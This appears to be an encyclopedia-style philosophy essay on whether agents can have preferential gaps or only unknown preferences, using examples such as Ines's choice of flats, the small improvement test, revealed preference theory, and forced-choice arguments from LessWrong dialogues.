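# Whether agents can lack preferences or are only ignorant of them

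## Having, lacking and not knowing a preference

A preference is a comparison between two options from an agent's point of view, as when a person prefers tea to coffee or a household prefers a larger flat to a newer one. An option is anything an agent might have to compare or choose, such as an act, an outcome, or a gamble over outcomes. Economists use preferences to explain and predict choices, some moral philosophers define well-being in terms of them, and decision theorists, who study how an agent ought to choose, build much of their subject on them. Most of this work assumes that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. That assumption fits badly with how often people say they do not know which of two options they prefer. It is not obvious whether these people have a preference they have failed to find or have no preference at all.

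Ines can rent either of two flats at the same price. One is above a market in the centre of town, and the other is by the river, with a garden and a forty-minute journey to work. When a friend asks which she prefers, she answers, "I don't know."

She may mean that she lacks facts about the flats. She would rather live over the market if the river floods the garden every spring, and would rather have the garden if it stays dry. She knows which flat she prefers in each case but not whether the garden floods, so a flood map would end her hesitation.

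Or she may have both the facts and a preference, but not recognise the preference. Her friend has noticed that every conversation about the flats comes back to the garden, and that Ines sounds a little unenthusiastic when she describes the market. If the friend is right, Ines has an unknown preference, one she has but cannot report.

People also say "I don't know" when they mean "I don't mind". Ines may rank the flats exactly equal, which is what decision theorists mean by indifference. This is a demanding condition. If it holds, taking five pounds a month off the rent of the market flat must make her prefer that flat, because it was exactly as good as the river flat and is now better.

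She may find that five pounds makes no difference. Neither flat is ahead, yet they are not level either; the garden and the market appeal to her in ways for which she has no rate of exchange. In that case she has a preferential gap: neither a strict preference nor indifference. (Philosophers call the check with the five pounds the small improvement test.)

The question may also make no sense. Suppose an advertisement offers a flat "on the floor above the top floor", and the friend asks whether Ines prefers it to the flat over the market. She can again say "I don't know", but no flat fits the description, so she has nothing to rank.

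The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of incomplete ranking by how an agent could complete them. In the first, only one completion is available, because the agent already has a full ranking but doesn't know all of it, and can discover the rest by observation, introspection or inference. In the second, several completions are possible and nothing yet determines which the agent will arrive at. In the third, no completion is possible. The entry's example is a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

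### The definitions in symbols

Decision theorists usually start from a single relation, weak preference. A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. They define the other relations between A and B, such as strict preference and indifference, by whether A ≽ B holds and whether B ≽ A holds.

| A ≽ B | B ≽ A | The agent | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strictly prefers A | A ≻ B |
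| no | yes | strictly prefers B | B ≻ A |
| yes | yes | is indifferent | A ∼ B |
| no | no | has a preferential gap | neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A |

Completeness requires that, for every pair of options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes it as an assumption of orthodox decision theory, though philosophers and economists dispute whether rationality requires it. Everyday choice often doesn't require it, since someone who prefers A to each of B, C, D and E can choose A without ranking the others.

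Transitivity is the condition that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. It constrains only the rankings an agent has, so an agent with gaps in its preferences can satisfy it.

A utility function u assigns a number to each option so that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Any rescaling that preserves the order of the numbers represents the same preferences. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other, so an agent with even one gap has no utility function in this sense. Neither does an agent who violates transitivity.

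Three baskets of fruit illustrate the difference between indifference and a gap in preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) compares basket X, with 3 apples and 4 oranges, and basket Y, with 1 apple and 7 oranges. A third basket, X⁺, has 4 apples and 4 oranges. Paul values each apple at 3 and each orange at 2, so u(X) = 17, u(Y) = 17 and u(X⁺) = 20. He is indifferent between X and Y and strictly prefers X⁺ to both.

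Ruth also prefers X⁺ to X, since it is the same basket with an apple added. But she has no settled rate for trading apples for oranges, and she has a gap between X and Y and another between X⁺ and Y. No single utility function describes her preferences. If a theorist gives X and Y the same number, X⁺ must get a higher number than Y, which represents a preference for X⁺ over Y that Ruth does not have. Giving X and Y different numbers represents a preference between those two baskets, which she also lacks.

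The usual remedy is a set of utility functions, with A ≽ B only where every function in the set ranks A at least as high as B. Let one function count an apple as 2 and an orange as 1, and let the other reverse the weights:

| Basket | 2 × apples + oranges | apples + 2 × oranges |
|---|---|---|
| X (3 apples, 4 oranges) | 10 | 11 |
| Y (1 apple, 7 oranges) | 9 | 15 |
| X⁺ (4 apples, 4 oranges) | 12 | 12 |

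Both functions put X⁺ above X. They disagree about X and Y, and about X⁺ and Y, and those disagreements are Ruth's gaps.

Researchers who collect comparisons from people do not always distinguish these cases. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) assumes complete preferences and allows three responses to a pair of items: the agent prefers one, prefers the other, or is "indecisive", which is written with the symbol for indifference. Ines would produce the same data point whether she had an unknown preference between two flats, had a gap, or valued them equally, though the paper does go on to model different causes of indecision. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), which concerns the French platform for university admissions, separates indifference from a missing comparison but describes the missing comparison as "lack of information". This fairly describes the position of an administrator,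 who sees only what an applicant has entered, but the applicant may not lack information about herself.

### Three accounts of what a preference is

Whether Ines has an unrecognised preference depends partly on what a preference is. On one account, it is a disposition to choose. Guala, in *Preferences*, compares it to solubility and fragility. Salt is soluble even while dry in the jar, and people knew this long before they knew any chemistry. On this account, saying that Ines prefers the river flat means that something in her would lead her to choose it in the right circumstances.

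An agent's choice depends on her beliefs as well as her preferences. In Guala's example, Vincent and Tony both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but believes it is closed tonight. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences, so nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed.

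For Guala, a disposition can count as a preference whatever produces it. Tony, for example, falls ill after eating pepperoni pizza. He later refuses it from a gut feeling, then because he remembers the illness, and eventually out of habit, without thinking. Guala counts all of these refusals as manifestations of one preference. He also ascribes preferences to hermit crabs, which give up a good shell less readily than a poor one when experimenters shock them.

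On this account, an unknown preference is a disposition that nothing has yet triggered, or that the agent has acted on without noticing. An agent who lacks a preference has no such disposition. If Ines lacks a preference between the two flats, she would not reliably choose either one, with her beliefs held fixed. *The shutdown problem*, an essay on designing artificial agents that people can switch off, adopts a definition of this kind and uses "preference" as shorthand for reliable choice. But an indifferent agent does not reliably choose either option either. To tell indifference from a gap, a dispositional theorist has to look at further dispositions, such as what the agent would do if one of the options improved.

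Others hold that a preference is a comparative attitude that normally causes choices but is distinct from them. The best-known version is the philosopher Daniel Hausman's. According to *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021), he holds that an agent prefers A to B if and only if she evaluates A as better than B after taking every relevant consideration into account. This fits how people talk about preferences among things they could never choose between, such as winning one lottery prize rather than another. On this view, an agent lacks a preference if she has made no such overall evaluation, and has an unknown preference if she has made one without recognising it, much as someone can be jealous without realising it.

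The attitude account implies that gaps are common. If Ines has not yet thought about the flats, she has no overall evaluation of them, even if ten minutes' thought would produce one. Thoma points out that decision theory describes options very finely. The object of a preference might be drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one is not running late, with enough left for one's flatmate, rather than just drinking coffee. She finds it implausible that people have a separate attitude to each such option, even when they act intentionally and for reasons, and concludes that decision theorists should not read preferences as attitudes. A defender of the attitude account could accept that people lack these attitudes and reply that they have far fewer preferences than the theory ascribes to them.

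Thoma, like many economists, favours the view that a preference is a theorist's summary of behaviour. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer demand on choices alone. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe the general view as holding that preferences are "nothing but constructs re-describing people's behavioural dispositions". The word "dispositions" brings this close to Guala's position, but Guala takes a preference to have a real causal basis in the chooser, whatever that basis may be. On the summary view the theorist makes no claim about causes, and "Ines prefers the river flat" summarises what she does or would do.

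On the summary account, it is hard to lack a preference. In the simplest version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, X ≽ Y holds whenever the agent chooses X from some set that also contains Y, and the agent must choose at least one option from every set. Ines therefore chooses at least one flat from the set that contains only the two flats, so she weakly prefers at least one to the other. The same reasoning applies to any pair of options, so her preferences are complete as long as the theory covers her choice from every set. If observers have not yet seen her choose, only their records are incomplete. When she says "I don't know", she is at most declining to predict her own choice.

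*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* notes, citing the economist Michael Mandler, that it is natural to take psychological preferences to be incomplete and revealed preferences, which a theorist constructs from choices, to be complete. Since both can be true of the same person at once, some disagreement about whether people can lack preferences is verbal, but not all of it. Suppose that, if the letting agent pressed her, Ines would reliably take the first flat on the list out of a habit she is unaware of, and that the river flat is first. On Guala's account, she prefers the river flat as things stand, without knowing it, because a habit is a sufficient basis for a preference. On Hausman's account, she has no preference, because she has not judged either flat better. The two accounts agree about what she would do, but disagree about whether she has a preference to discover.

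### Not knowing which, and not knowing that there is none

In *Ignorance and investigation*, Haas and Vogt define ignorance as the absence of knowledge. Since only truths can be known, a person can lack knowledge either because she has missed a truth or because there is no truth to know. The question "Which flat do I prefer, or are they equal?" has three possible answers: A ≻ B, B ≻ A and A ∼ B. If Ines has an unknown preference, either A ≻ B or B ≻ A is true, and she is ignorant of which. If she has a gap, all three answers are false. She then cannot be ignorant of which flat she prefers, just as an only child cannot be ignorant of her brother's name, but she can be ignorant of the fact that she has no preference.

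An observer who knew everything about Ines could tell her which flat she prefers if she has a preference she doesn't know about. If she has a gap instead, the observer could tell her only that she prefers neither flat and does not rank them equally. Ines could say "I don't know which I prefer" just as sincerely and truthfully in either case. The puzzle is whether both cases are possible and, if they are, what about her determines which one she is in.

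A person who mistakes a gap for an unknown preference will search for something that does not exist. Haas and Vogt describe a form of ignorance in which someone has many thoughts about a thing that does not exist, such as a philosopher with a detailed theory of Platonic Forms in a world without Forms. Ines can misdirect her effort in the same way. She visits both flats again, lists their advantages, sleeps on it, and checks whether she feels disappointed when she imagines losing one of them. These are sensible ways to find an existing preference, but if she has none, nothing she finds can be the right answer. She may conclude that she has not looked hard enough, and keep looking until she has lost both flats.

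Ines may instead come away firmly leaning towards the garden and say that she has found out what she wanted. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought this misdescribes how people weigh reasons. The process, he wrote, is "not one of discovering such precise weights but of assigning them". If Ines discovered her preference, a friend who had earlier guessed "the market" was wrong about what she preferred, but if she formed it while weighing the reasons, the friend's only mistake was to assume that she already had a preference.

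Her search may still have been useful. Haas and Vogt point out that centuries of argument about atoms and the void produced much physics that is valuable whether or not either exists. The visits may teach Ines about the noise and the damp, and comparing the flats may give her a preference she did not have before. Her mistake is to assume that the result shows what she wanted all along.

Ines could also make the opposite mistake, taking a preference she doesn't know about for a lack of one. She may then toss a coin and spend a year above the market when she had preferred the garden from the start, and might have realized this with another hour's thought. An impatient friend suggests that she just sign for one of them, because whichever she signs for will be the one she preferred.

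## Whether a forced choice shows that a preference exists

The friend's advice to Ines relies on an argument that, if it works, rules out preferential gaps altogether:

1. Anyone can put two options to a person and make her choose.
2. She will take the first, take the second, or let something else decide, such as a coin.
3. If she takes one, she ranks it at least as high as the other. If she lets the coin decide, she is indifferent.
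4. So, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Someone who says "I don't know which I prefer" would then always have an undiscovered preference or simply not mind.

Step 1 grants a little too much, since nobody can offer a person the pyramids at Giza or the giant panda, so she can only guess what she would do. Step 2 is hard to reject. If Ines signs neither lease, other tenants will take the flats and she will stay where she is, an outcome she could also have avoided. Most of the dispute is about step 3.

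### A state that is neither preference nor indifference

*How Not to be Stupid* (Psy-Kosh, 2009) is part of a series on the rationality forum LessWrong that was meant to build Bayesian decision theory step by step. Psy-Kosh imagines someone who claims to rank A neither above B, nor below it, nor level with it, but is forced to choose between them. If she can say that she would choose A, he concludes that she ranks A higher. If she leaves the choice to a coin or another person, he takes her to be indifferent, or at least indifferent enough that the discomfort of deciding matters more to her than the result. If she still denies having any ranking, he admits that he does not know what she means.

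He calls this the weakest point he can find in his case. An earlier version of the post contained what he took to be a proof that rational agents can compare everything. He withdrew it in a note added on 29 April 2009, leaving only a request for an explanation.

One commenter suggested that preferences over incompletely described situations might have a structure like that of games in John Conway's theory of combinatorial games. In that theory, a game A can be neither better than, worse than nor equal to a game B. Roughly, this happens when there are other games C and D such that A + C > B + C but A + D < B + D, where adding games means playing them side by side. Psy-Kosh said elsewhere in the thread that he was ranking complete states of the universe, which leave no C or D to add. Even so, the example shows that "neither above, below nor level" can have a precise meaning. Ruth's fruit baskets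 show the same thing with fully described options. She knows exactly what is in X and Y, but one of her two weightings favours X and the other favours Y.

Another commenter asked why the person could not answer the challenge by thinking longer and gathering evidence. The commenter argued that if a powerful being forbids that, it has changed the situation, and the person's answer no longer shows how she ranks the original options. Someone replied that the challenge concerns only final, stable preferences, but added that not everyone agrees these must rank every pair. The commenter then asked how anyone could know that their preference was final.

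Coin tosses are also a problem for step 3, because tossing a coin does not prove indifference. Ines might toss one because she cannot settle between the flats, and still toss it after the landlord takes five pounds off the rent of the market flat. If she were indifferent, the discount would have made her prefer that flat, so in this case she has a gap in her preferences.

The friend also said that whichever flat Ines signs for will be the one she preferred. A commenter who is frightened of roller coasters gave a reason to doubt that she would have preferred it before signing. At a theme park he prefers the tea cups, rides them, and has no regrets. If he had ridden the roller coaster instead, he would have found out how good it is and preferred that. We therefore cannot infer what he preferred beforehand from his satisfaction afterwards. Signing for the river flat might likewise give Ines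 a taste for gardens.

### Reading preferences off choices

Revealed preference theory gives step 3 better support. Samuelson's weak axiom requires, roughly, that a person who takes A when she could have had B does not take B on another occasion when she could have had A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of choices, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. An economist can therefore work out a ranking that fits what a household buys and use it to predict what the household will buy next, without asking anyone what they feel. If a preference is nothing more than such a pattern of choices, step 3 is true by definition.

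But then step 4 is only about the preferences that a theorist constructs from Ines's choices, and those can be complete even if her attitudes have gaps. The friend's advice also becomes useless, because telling Ines that she prefers whichever lease she signs doesn't help her decide which one to sign.

Those who think that preferences are more than patterns need some other reason to accept step 3. Dietrich and List defend the view that preferences are real phenomena, like electrons. Physicists who infer an electron from a track in a detector have to rule out other particles that could have left it. Likewise, an observer who infers a preference from a signature has to rule out habit, haste and whim.

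The usual inference from choice to preference assumes that the person's preferences have no gaps. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, noted that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly if the theorist assumes that preferences are complete. In that case, a person weakly prefers x to y if and only if she selects x when offered the two. Without that assumption, the problem is more complicated, because a person with a gap between x and y will also select one of them if she has to leave the shop with something. The forced-choice argument is therefore circular, because it relies on completeness to infer a preference from the selection, and completeness is what it is meant to establish.

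A theorist who looks only at choices does not have to accept completeness either. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) disputed the common belief among economists that revealed preferences must be complete. They weakened the weak axiom of revealed preference and argued that an observer may then be able to tell from an agent's choices whether she is indecisive or indifferent.

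Ruth's choices show why the weak axiom has to be weakened. Offered baskets X and Y, she might take X. Offered X, Y and X⁺, which is X with an extra apple, she would never take X, but she might take Y, since she has no preference between Y and X⁺. She has then taken X when she could have had Y, and Y when she could have had X, which the axiom forbids even though neither choice is odd. An agent who was indifferent between X and Y and preferred X⁺ to X would have taken X⁺ from the three. Ruth's first choice alone would have looked like a preference for X, and it took several related choices to show that she lacked a preference between X and Y. This is harder to show with actual people, and *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes separating strict preference, indifference and indecisiveness as a challenging task.

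### Whether a mile is heavier than an hour

*A short dialogue on comparability of values*, by the LessWrong user cousin_it, raises a different objection to the argument (GreaterWrong, 2023). One speaker asks whether all of a person's values are comparable, such as a candlelit dinner and a sunset walk on a beach. The other says they are, because you can ask the person to choose, and if she cannot, she probably values the two about equally. The first speaker then asks whether a mile is heavier than an hour, though neither has a weight.

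The second speaker protests that it is nonsense to ask whether a mile is heavier than an hour. The first replies that people cannot answer this question either, so by the same reasoning they must think that a mile and an hour weigh about the same. The second speaker says that the question about value at least feels meaningful. The first answers that questions about gods and demons also feel meaningful, and they may not be about anything real. The second speaker then argues that people's actions show what they value, as when someone in a room has to press one of two buttons. The first speaker puts a person in a room with two buttons, one labelled "one mile is heavier than one hour" and the other "vice versa". The second speaker loses his temper, and the dialogue ends. A commenter suggested adding a third button for equal weights.

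In his explanation of the joke, cousin_it says that you can ask people anything at all, so the act of asking cannot be evidence that a question is meaningful. The point can be put in terms of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that a person has a preference or is indifferent, and let E be the event that she presses some button. E is evidence for H only if it is likelier when H is true than when H is false. If she must press a button, then

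P(E | H) = P(E | not H) = 1,

and the ratio of the two is 1. An observer who learns only that she pressed something should be exactly as confident in H as before.

The dialogue does not show that asking Ines about the flats is like asking her about miles and hours. In her *Introduction* to a volume on incommensurable values, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that every comparison is in terms of some value, which has to apply to both items. When it doesn't, she calls the items noncomparable. Fried eggs and the number nine are noncomparable in the beauty of their sound, because neither is the kind of thing that could sound beautiful. Two items are incomparable when the value applies to both but no positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them. A mile and an hour are noncomparable in weight, but the two flats are not noncomparable as places to live, because a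 tenant can want to live in either.

In Chang's view, practical reason never requires anyone to compare noncomparable items, so a defender of forced choice could set the mile and the hour aside as irrelevant to decisions. That would show only that the question about the flats makes sense, not that Ines must either have a preference or be indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of cereal and oatmeal for breakfast. Both are breakfasts, but if they are incommensurable, it may be impossible to determine whether one is better or they are equally good. Chang doubts that anything is incomparable, but she proposes that items can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She and the encyclopedia are discussing how good things are, not what people prefer, but the argument about preferences has the same gap, because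 a question can make sense even if none of the offered answers is true.

### Two replies to the dialogue

One commenter on the post wrote that people's actions imply preferences to the extent that those actions are consistent. On this view, what people say when asked about their preferences is irrelevant.

Consistent choices provide evidence of a preference that a single forced choice cannot. If Ines were picking between two flats at random, with an even chance of each, the probability of her making the same choice ten times in a row would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. An observer who saw ten identical choices could reasonably conclude that she was not choosing at random. But the qualification "to the extent that they are consistent" allows for pairs between which people choose inconsistently, and the commenter's principle implies no preference in those cases. The reply therefore supports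 the existence of many individual preferences, but not the claim about every pair in step 4. It also helps little with choices that people make only once. Ines will sign one lease, and an observer would need many of her other choices to compare it with.

People can also choose consistently even when a question has no answer. A person in the room with the nonsense buttons might press "one mile is heavier than one hour" every time, because that button is on the left or because a mile seems bulkier to her. After a hundred presses, an observer could confidently predict the next one. The presses show something about her, perhaps that she favours the left, but they do not show that her disposition concerns what is written on the buttons.

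In the same thread, cousin_it added that a list of preferences inferred from people's actions would look messy and selfish, and that people would not endorse it if they saw it. A later commenter who defended the behavioural side conceded that humans do not seem to satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that both asking people and watching them choose are attempts to infer "something that doesn't exist from something easily observable". The commenter said that a person can be said to currently prefer the expected outcome of a choice she actually makes, but thought this definition weak and circular.

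The other reply is about what the buttons do. The commenter borrowed a model from updateless decision theory, in which an agent works out how the outcomes it cares about depend on its own output. When buttons are labeled "2+2=5" and "2+2=7", the physical results of pressing them are unrelated to the arithmetic. But people care about physical results, such as the dinner that a button for a candlelit dinner can lead to, whether or not they fully understand what their actions will bring about.

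This reply is better, as a change to the wiring shows. Suppose the mile button pays ten pounds and the hour button pays five, and the person knows this. She will press the mile button every time, which will reveal that she prefers ten pounds to five. The labels no longer matter, because she is choosing between sums of money. If nobody has told her about the money, the same presses do not reveal that preference. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) argues that defenders of the theory must allow mental states a limited role in describing an agent's options, but can still treat preference itself as a matter of behaviour.

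So the reply restores step 1 for options with real results that the chooser understands. Ines chooses a home when she signs a lease, whereas someone who presses the mile button does not judge a weight. (A lease on a flat above the top floor would be more like the mile button, since it could not give her anywhere to live.) But step 3 also requires that Ines ranked the flats before signing. The results of signing explain why it matters which lease she signs, but they don't show that she had a ranking. Even though the flats matter to her and she knows what each lease would bring, she may have no rate at which she would trade the garden for the market.

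### Consistent choices by an agent who knows nothing

*Preferences under ignorance* (Gossner and Kuzmics 2018) describes an agent who chooses consistently among options whose results she cares about, but has no idea which options are better. This example counts against a defender of forced choice who combines the two replies and argues that anyone who chooses this way must have preferences among the options.

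*Preferences under Ignorance*, a working paper (Gossner and Kuzmics, 2015), includes a story about a game show. A contestant sees one basket of coloured balls after another and takes one ball from each. A lottery sets the dollar value of each colour only after her last choice. She then learns her collection's total value and can either accept that sum or give it up for a prize. She has no reason beforehand to favour any colour, but she can choose a rule for picking balls.

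A small version with 300 baskets, each holding two balls, shows how the rule matters. One hundred baskets hold red and green, 100 hold red and blue, and 100 hold green and blue. The lottery will pick one of the three colours, with equal chances for each. Balls of that colour will be worth $3 each, and the others will be worth nothing. Opting out pays $300.

| Rule | If red pays | If green pays | If blue pays | Average | Average with the opt-out |
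|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red before green before blue | $600 | $300 | $0 | $300 | $400 |
| Take each colour from half the baskets that hold it | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Red over green, green over blue, blue over red | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |

Without the prize, all three rules have the same average winnings, because a ball of any colour is worth a dollar on average. The first rule has the widest spread of results, since the contestant collects 200 red balls, 100 green and no blue. The prize makes that spread valuable, because she keeps $600 if red pays and exchanges her worthless collection for $300 if blue pays. Spread raises the value of a financial option for the same reason. A contestant who cares only about her average winnings should therefore pick a strict order of colours and stick to it, and any of the six orders will do equally well.

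Gossner and Kuzmics prove a general version. In their model, the agent knows how often each set of options will come up, every set of two or more options comes up sometimes, and the size of the outside prize is random. If the agent is not too averse to risk, every optimal rule is strictly consistent, meaning it follows a complete and transitive ranking without ties. The proof uses the fraction of the time that a rule picks each option. If a rule is not strictly consistent, its fractions are an average of the fractions that strict rankings produce. Mixing those rankings therefore gives the same expected gain with more spread, and at least one of them must be better than the original rule.

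The result depends on her attitude to risk. Because the prize may turn out to be tiny, a sufficiently risk-averse agent wants to minimize spread. If the sets of options treat every option alike, she does best to choose among everything on offer with equal odds, and every strict ranking is worse. Some rules with cycles, such as the third in the table, are also among the least risky. Gossner and Kuzmics restate the theorem for an agent with a fixed degree of risk aversion. In their version, she should behave as if she had strict preferences when the stakes are low enough, and as if she were indifferent when they are high enough.

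An agent's apparent ranking can even contradict her beliefs. In one example, exactly one of three options, a, b and c, will turn out to be valuable, and the options do not come up equally often. Option a is slightly more likely than the others to be the valuable one. Yet ranking b first, c second and a last beats ranking a first when the outside prize is very probably small. An observer would conclude that the agent likes a least, though she thinks it is the most likely to be valuable.

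The contestant passes every consistency test that revealed preference theorists set. She always takes red over green, and she cares about the money. Now suppose a stranger offers her one extra ball to keep, whatever happens in the game. If she cares only about average winnings, she has no reason to ask for red, and she will take green if a dollar comes with it. She prefers having some fixed order of colours to having none, but she is indifferent between a red ball and a green one. A revealed preference theorist can account for this by treating "a red ball in the game" and "a red ball from a stranger" as different options, much as Thoma's concession allows. But then the theorist can't infer from her choices in the game which colour to give her as a present.

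This theorem is about what such an agent should do, and Gossner and Kuzmics do not claim to have observed anyone doing it. It does fit their starting observation. Studies of household purchases, including supermarket scanner data, have found that most households choose fairly consistently but differ widely in their apparent preferences. Economists usually take this consistency as a sign that each household knows what it likes. In the model, households could also show this pattern if each had adopted a different ranking without knowing which goods were better for it.

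The contestant has clear preferences about money and just doesn't know what the balls are worth, so she does not have a preferential gap. The model therefore removes a reason for thinking that gaps don't exist, without giving any reason to think that they do. If Ines moved every year and always took the flat with a garden, her friend could predict her next choice but would still not know whether she preferred gardens or had merely settled on a rule to spare herself the search.

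## How to tell a missing preference from indifference and from an unknown preference

If five pounds off the rent does not make Ines prefer the market flat, she was not indifferent between the flats to begin with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at this reasoning in 1954, Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, gives the steps in full. Write A⁺ for a slightly improved version of A:

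1. The agent prefers neither A to B nor B to A.
2. She prefers A⁺ to A.
3. She does not prefer A⁺ to B.
4. If she prefers A⁺ to A and is indifferent between A and B, she prefers A⁺ to B.
5. So she is not indifferent between A and B (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So she has a preferential gap between A and B (from 1 and 5).

Premises 1 to 3 describe one agent's preferences. Premise 4 is a general principle that follows from transitivity. Suppose that A⁺ ≻ A and A ∼ B. Then A⁺ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so by transitivity A⁺ ≽ B. If B ≽ A⁺ were also true, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A⁺ would give A ≽ A⁺, which contradicts A⁺ ≻ A. So A⁺ ≽ B is true and B ≽ A⁺ is false, which is what A⁺ ≻ B means.

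Some philosophers present the argument without premise 4. They assume that A and B are equal and substitute one for the other in the comparison with A⁺. Raleigh replies that this substitution tacitly assumes premise 4. Logic alone does not allow us to swap two different options just because an agent ranks them equally.

### Sartre's student and a holiday

Jean-Paul Sartre had a pupil who had to choose between going to England to join the Free French Forces and staying at home to look after his mother. Suppose he has good estimates of how much he could contribute and how miserable she would be without him, and still prefers neither option. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* tests whether he is indifferent by letting him contribute a little more. Say a recruiter offers him a slightly more useful posting, which he prefers to the ordinary one. If he had been indifferent between leaving and staying,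 he would now prefer to leave. But he is as torn as before, so he was not indifferent.

The same paper gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings, and one in Lisbon, which is cheaper. Suppose the hotel in Lisbon adds free breakfast. A traveller who likes breakfast prefers Lisbon with it to Lisbon without it. If she still prefers neither city, she has a gap. If she never eats breakfast, premise 2 is false and her answer doesn't show whether she has a gap.

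She can also find out how wide the gap is. An indifferent traveller would choose the Lisbon trip if its price fell by even £1, but she might stay undecided when it falls by £20 or £80, and choose Lisbon when it falls by £200.

A coin toss seems a fine way to choose a holiday but a poor way to decide whether to leave one's mother. The two choices have the same structure but different stakes. Someone's unwillingness to toss a coin is therefore weak evidence that she lacks a preference, as she may just think the matter is too serious for a coin toss.

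### What the test leaves open

A woman lifts two suitcases and cannot tell which is heavier. She adds a pair of socks to the first. She knows it is now heavier than it was, but she still cannot tell whether it is heavier than the second. Her answers follow the same pattern as the student's. The first suitcase weighs 18.2 kilograms, the second weighs 18.9, and the socks weigh 0.1, so she would be wrong to conclude that neither suitcase was heavier and that they were not equally heavy.

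The test is valid, in that nobody can accept its premises and reject its conclusion. What a person reports, however, is that she can't say she prefers A, or B, or A⁺ to B. Premises 1 and 3 require more than this. They require that she does not prefer them. Philosophers have explained the reports in at least five ways:

| Explanation | Its defenders | The agent and the options A and B |
|---|---|---|
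| Preferential gap | accept all four premises | She neither prefers one nor is indifferent |
| Intransitive indifference | accept 1, 2 and 3 but deny 4 | She is indifferent |
| Unknown preference | accept 2 and 4 but deny 1 or 3 | She prefers one or is indifferent, and does not know which |
| Vagueness | accept 2 and 4 but deny that 1 and 3 are determinately true | She prefers one or is indifferent, but it is indeterminate which |
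| Parity | accept all four premises | She has compared them and finds them on a par |

The case for a gap is that it lets us accept what people say about their own preferences and explains why the student still hesitates even with the better posting. He cares about his mother and about the war, but he has no rate at which he would exchange one for the other, just as Ruth had none for apples and oranges.

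Raleigh himself objects to premise 4. Anyone who accepts the first three premises must give up either completeness or transitivity. Defenders of the test give up completeness, but someone could equally assume completeness, infer from premise 1 that the agent is indifferent between A and B, and conclude that premise 4 is false. De Sousa gave the example of a woman who prefers $1,500 to $1,000 but prefers neither sum to her virtue. One could describe her as indifferent between her virtue and each sum, though de Sousa preferred to call the alternatives incomparable.

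The reversed argument describes some cases better. Suppose someone likes sweet tea but can taste only fairly large differences in sweetness. Three cups contain one, two and three units of sugar, and he can tell the third from the first but not the second from either. He prefers the third cup to the first, but taste gives him no reason to choose between the second and either of the others. This is the pattern of the small improvement test, but here it is caused by his dull palate. The student's case is different because he clearly perceives the difference between leaving and staying.

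Raleigh is right that the test alone cannot show that completeness is the principle to give up. But the two descriptions agree about every strict preference the agent has, and differ over whether to call the remaining relation "indifference". If indifference means ranking the options exactly equal, so that either can replace the other in any comparison, the woman with the two sums of money is not indifferent. A theorist who still calls her indifferent is using the word in a weaker sense, and can no longer give equal numbers to options she is indifferent between.

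### Ignorance and vagueness

The suitcases illustrate the view that the student either has a preference or is indifferent, but does not know which. According to Raleigh, Donald Regan argued that a fully rational person would never be justified in making the judgments in premises 1 to 3, and should judge only that she is uncertain how the options compare. If the student prefers to stay, premise 1 is false. If he is exactly indifferent, he prefers the better posting to staying, so premise 3 is false. Either way, he cannot say which premise is false.

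Epistemicism is the most thorough version of this view. It began as a theory of vague words, according to which a man stops being bald at an exact number of hairs, although nobody can find out what that number is. Applied to the student, it implies that leaving overtakes staying at an exact level of usefulness, and that he could not discover that level by any amount of reflection. Ines's ignorance in the case where her friend notices how she talks about the garden is of a different kind, because she could cure it by listening to herself.

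Epistemicism lets theorists keep completeness, transitivity and ordinary logic. But it requires some fact to make it true that the student's preference switches at one point rather than slightly further along. A suitcase has a mass regardless of who lifts it, but it is much less clear what the corresponding fact about the student could be, particularly if a preference is an overall evaluation and he has not managed to make one.

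*AI Agents and Hard Choices* calls epistemicism a minority position and rejects it, though it doesn't argue against it at length. Its main reason is that the student's choice would still seem hard if he could predict exactly what he would achieve in the war and how his mother would fare. This rules out the idea that he lacks only facts about the outcomes, but it is weaker against the view that he lacks a fact about himself. He could know everything that would happen and still not know how much he cares about each part of it.

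John Broome explains hard cases by arguing that "better than" is vague, so there is no determinate answer to be ignorant of. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, he compares one fixed option, such as a career as a clarinettist, with a range of legal careers from dreadful to superb. Music is better at one end and law is better at the other, with a zone in between where neither seems better. If the zone contains more than one legal career, Broome says, there are two possibilities. For all the legal careers in the zone, the claims that law is better and that music is better may both be false, as defenders of incomparability hold. Or both claims may be neither true nor false, like the claim that a man with thinning hair is bald.

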